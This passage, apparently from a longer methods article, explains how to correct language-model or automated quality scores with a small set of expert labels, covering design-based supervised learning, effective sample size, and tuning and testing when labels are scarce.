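A study like Sui's needs to estimate how quality changes with surprise, not just an average. Egami and colleagues designed a method for this, which they call design-based supervised learning. The researcher chooses the probability that experts will label each text, and then trains a model on the labelled texts to predict expert labels from the scores and any other useful features, such as length. The prediction for each labelled text has to come from a model trained on other texts. Every text then gets an adjusted label:

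- If experts didn't label the text, the adjusted label is the prediction.
- If they did, it is prediction + (expert label − prediction) / probability of labelling.

Suppose experts label one passage in 50. The model predicts a rating of 7 for a labelled passage, and the experts give it 6. Its adjusted label is 7 + (6 − 7) × 50, or −43. This is far below any sensible rating because the error is multiplied by 50 to represent the errors on 49 other passages that no expert read. On average, the adjusted labels equal the ratings that experts would have given. The researcher then runs the planned regression on the adjusted labels, in this case with surprise as the predictor.

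Without the second rule, the researcher would only be training a better scorer and trusting its predictions, even though it might still overrate surprising prose. With the second rule, poor predictions widen the interval but don't bias the result in large samples. The probability of sending a text to experts can vary between texts, as long as the researcher knows each probability and none is zero. For example, a study could send experts a larger share of the machine stories that score unusually high.

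Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 text-classification tasks, using labels from a language model. The aim was to estimate what share of the texts belonged to each category. With 100 expert labels, the results for three of the tasks were:

| | Misinformation | Emotion | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's labels | 77.6% | 70.3% | 56.6% |
| Intervals containing the true share, uncorrected | 0.6% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
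| Intervals containing the true share, corrected | 96.2% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Typical error, expert labels alone | 5.0 points | 3.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Typical error, corrected | 4.3 points | 3.2 points | 4.9 points |

The misinformation labels were the most accurate of the three, but the uncorrected intervals were almost always wrong. The correction made the intervals reliable on all three tasks. Compared with using the 100 expert labels alone, it reduced the typical error by about 14% on the first two tasks and only 2% on toxicity, where the model's labels were poor.

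The method requires the whole collection of texts before labelling starts. It also corrects scores only when they are the outcome variable in a regression. A study that uses quality scores to predict something else, such as sales, needs a different correction.

### How many labels does a scorer save?

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* measures the benefit of a scorer by the effective sample size, which is the number of expert labels that would give an equally narrow interval without any scores. Arawjo gives a formula for it, where n is the number of labelled texts, N the total number of texts and ρ the correlation between scores and expert labels:

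effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

For 60 labelled texts out of 5,000, this gives:

| Correlation with experts | Effective sample size | Share of labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 71 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 93 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 163 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 80% |

The share of labels saved is close to the square of the correlation between scores and labels, so a weak scorer saves very few. None of the automatic measures that Ryan and colleagues compared on five tasks had a Kendall correlation with human judgements above 0.4. If scores and labels are normally distributed, a Kendall correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a linear correlation of about 0.45, which would save about a fifth of the labels. WQRM's correlations with copy-editors' problem counts were 0.48 for news and 0.19 for answers, which would save about 23% and 4% of the labels needed to estimate the average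 number of problems.

Arawjo recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), and considers a judge with a squared correlation below 0.2 too poor to be worth using. At 0.4, adding the judge's scores is like having about 1.5 times as many expert labels. Even then, a study with 30 labels and 300 scored texts per group gains the equivalent of only 17 more labels per group.

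When a study compares two separate groups, scores can reduce the number of expert labels it needs only if they correlate with those labels within each group. A scorer that detects only authorship may correlate well with expert labels across all the stories, but the study would still need just as many labels.

Gao and colleagues show that when two systems write texts for the same instructions, the relevant correlation is between the difference in expert ratings and the difference in scores. A scorer therefore saves more labels when its score gaps closely track the strength of expert preferences. Using the same instructions for both systems also makes the corrected estimate more precise. In three of the six translation datasets they studied, comparing systems on separate inputs more than doubled the estimate's variance.

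Confirming an effect as small as Sui's would be a large project for an expert panel, even with the help of a fairly good scorer. As a rough guide, detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 780 independent expert ratings. If WQRM's scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.5, the correction would reduce that to about 590.

### When there are very few labels

The researcher has to estimate the weight λ from the expert labels, and a small sample can give a poor estimate. Mani and colleagues calculated when this makes the tuned correction worse than using the labels alone. For normally distributed data and a very large number of scored texts, the correction helps only if the correlation between scores and expert labels is above 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.13 for 60. Even with 20 labels and a useless scorer, the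 variance rises by only about 5%.

Choosing λ and calculating the interval from the same labels also tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues avoid this by splitting the labels in half, choosing λ on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. Splitting the labels raises the minimum correlation to 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.19 for 60.

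The usual significance test can also produce too many false findings in small samples. Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test instead. It swaps the two systems' results on a random subset of instructions, recalculates the corrected difference, and repeats this many times. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the recalculated ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The permutation test is less likely than the usual test to detect a real difference, but in simulations it was more reliable when labels were scarce. It assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

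Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 expert labels per group and never using fewer than 15. Design-based supervised learning has a similar problem with small samples. According to *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), with only 25 labels, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on all 17 classification tasks. That is far better than using uncorrected labels, but still below 95% on some tasks.

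Researchers disagree about whether to use resampling when labels are few. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends intervals based on resampling in this case. But in Arawjo's simulations of ordinary, uncorrected data, most resampling methods gave intervals that were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. A researcher with only 20 or 30 labels could simulate data like the study's and check how often the chosen interval contains the true value.
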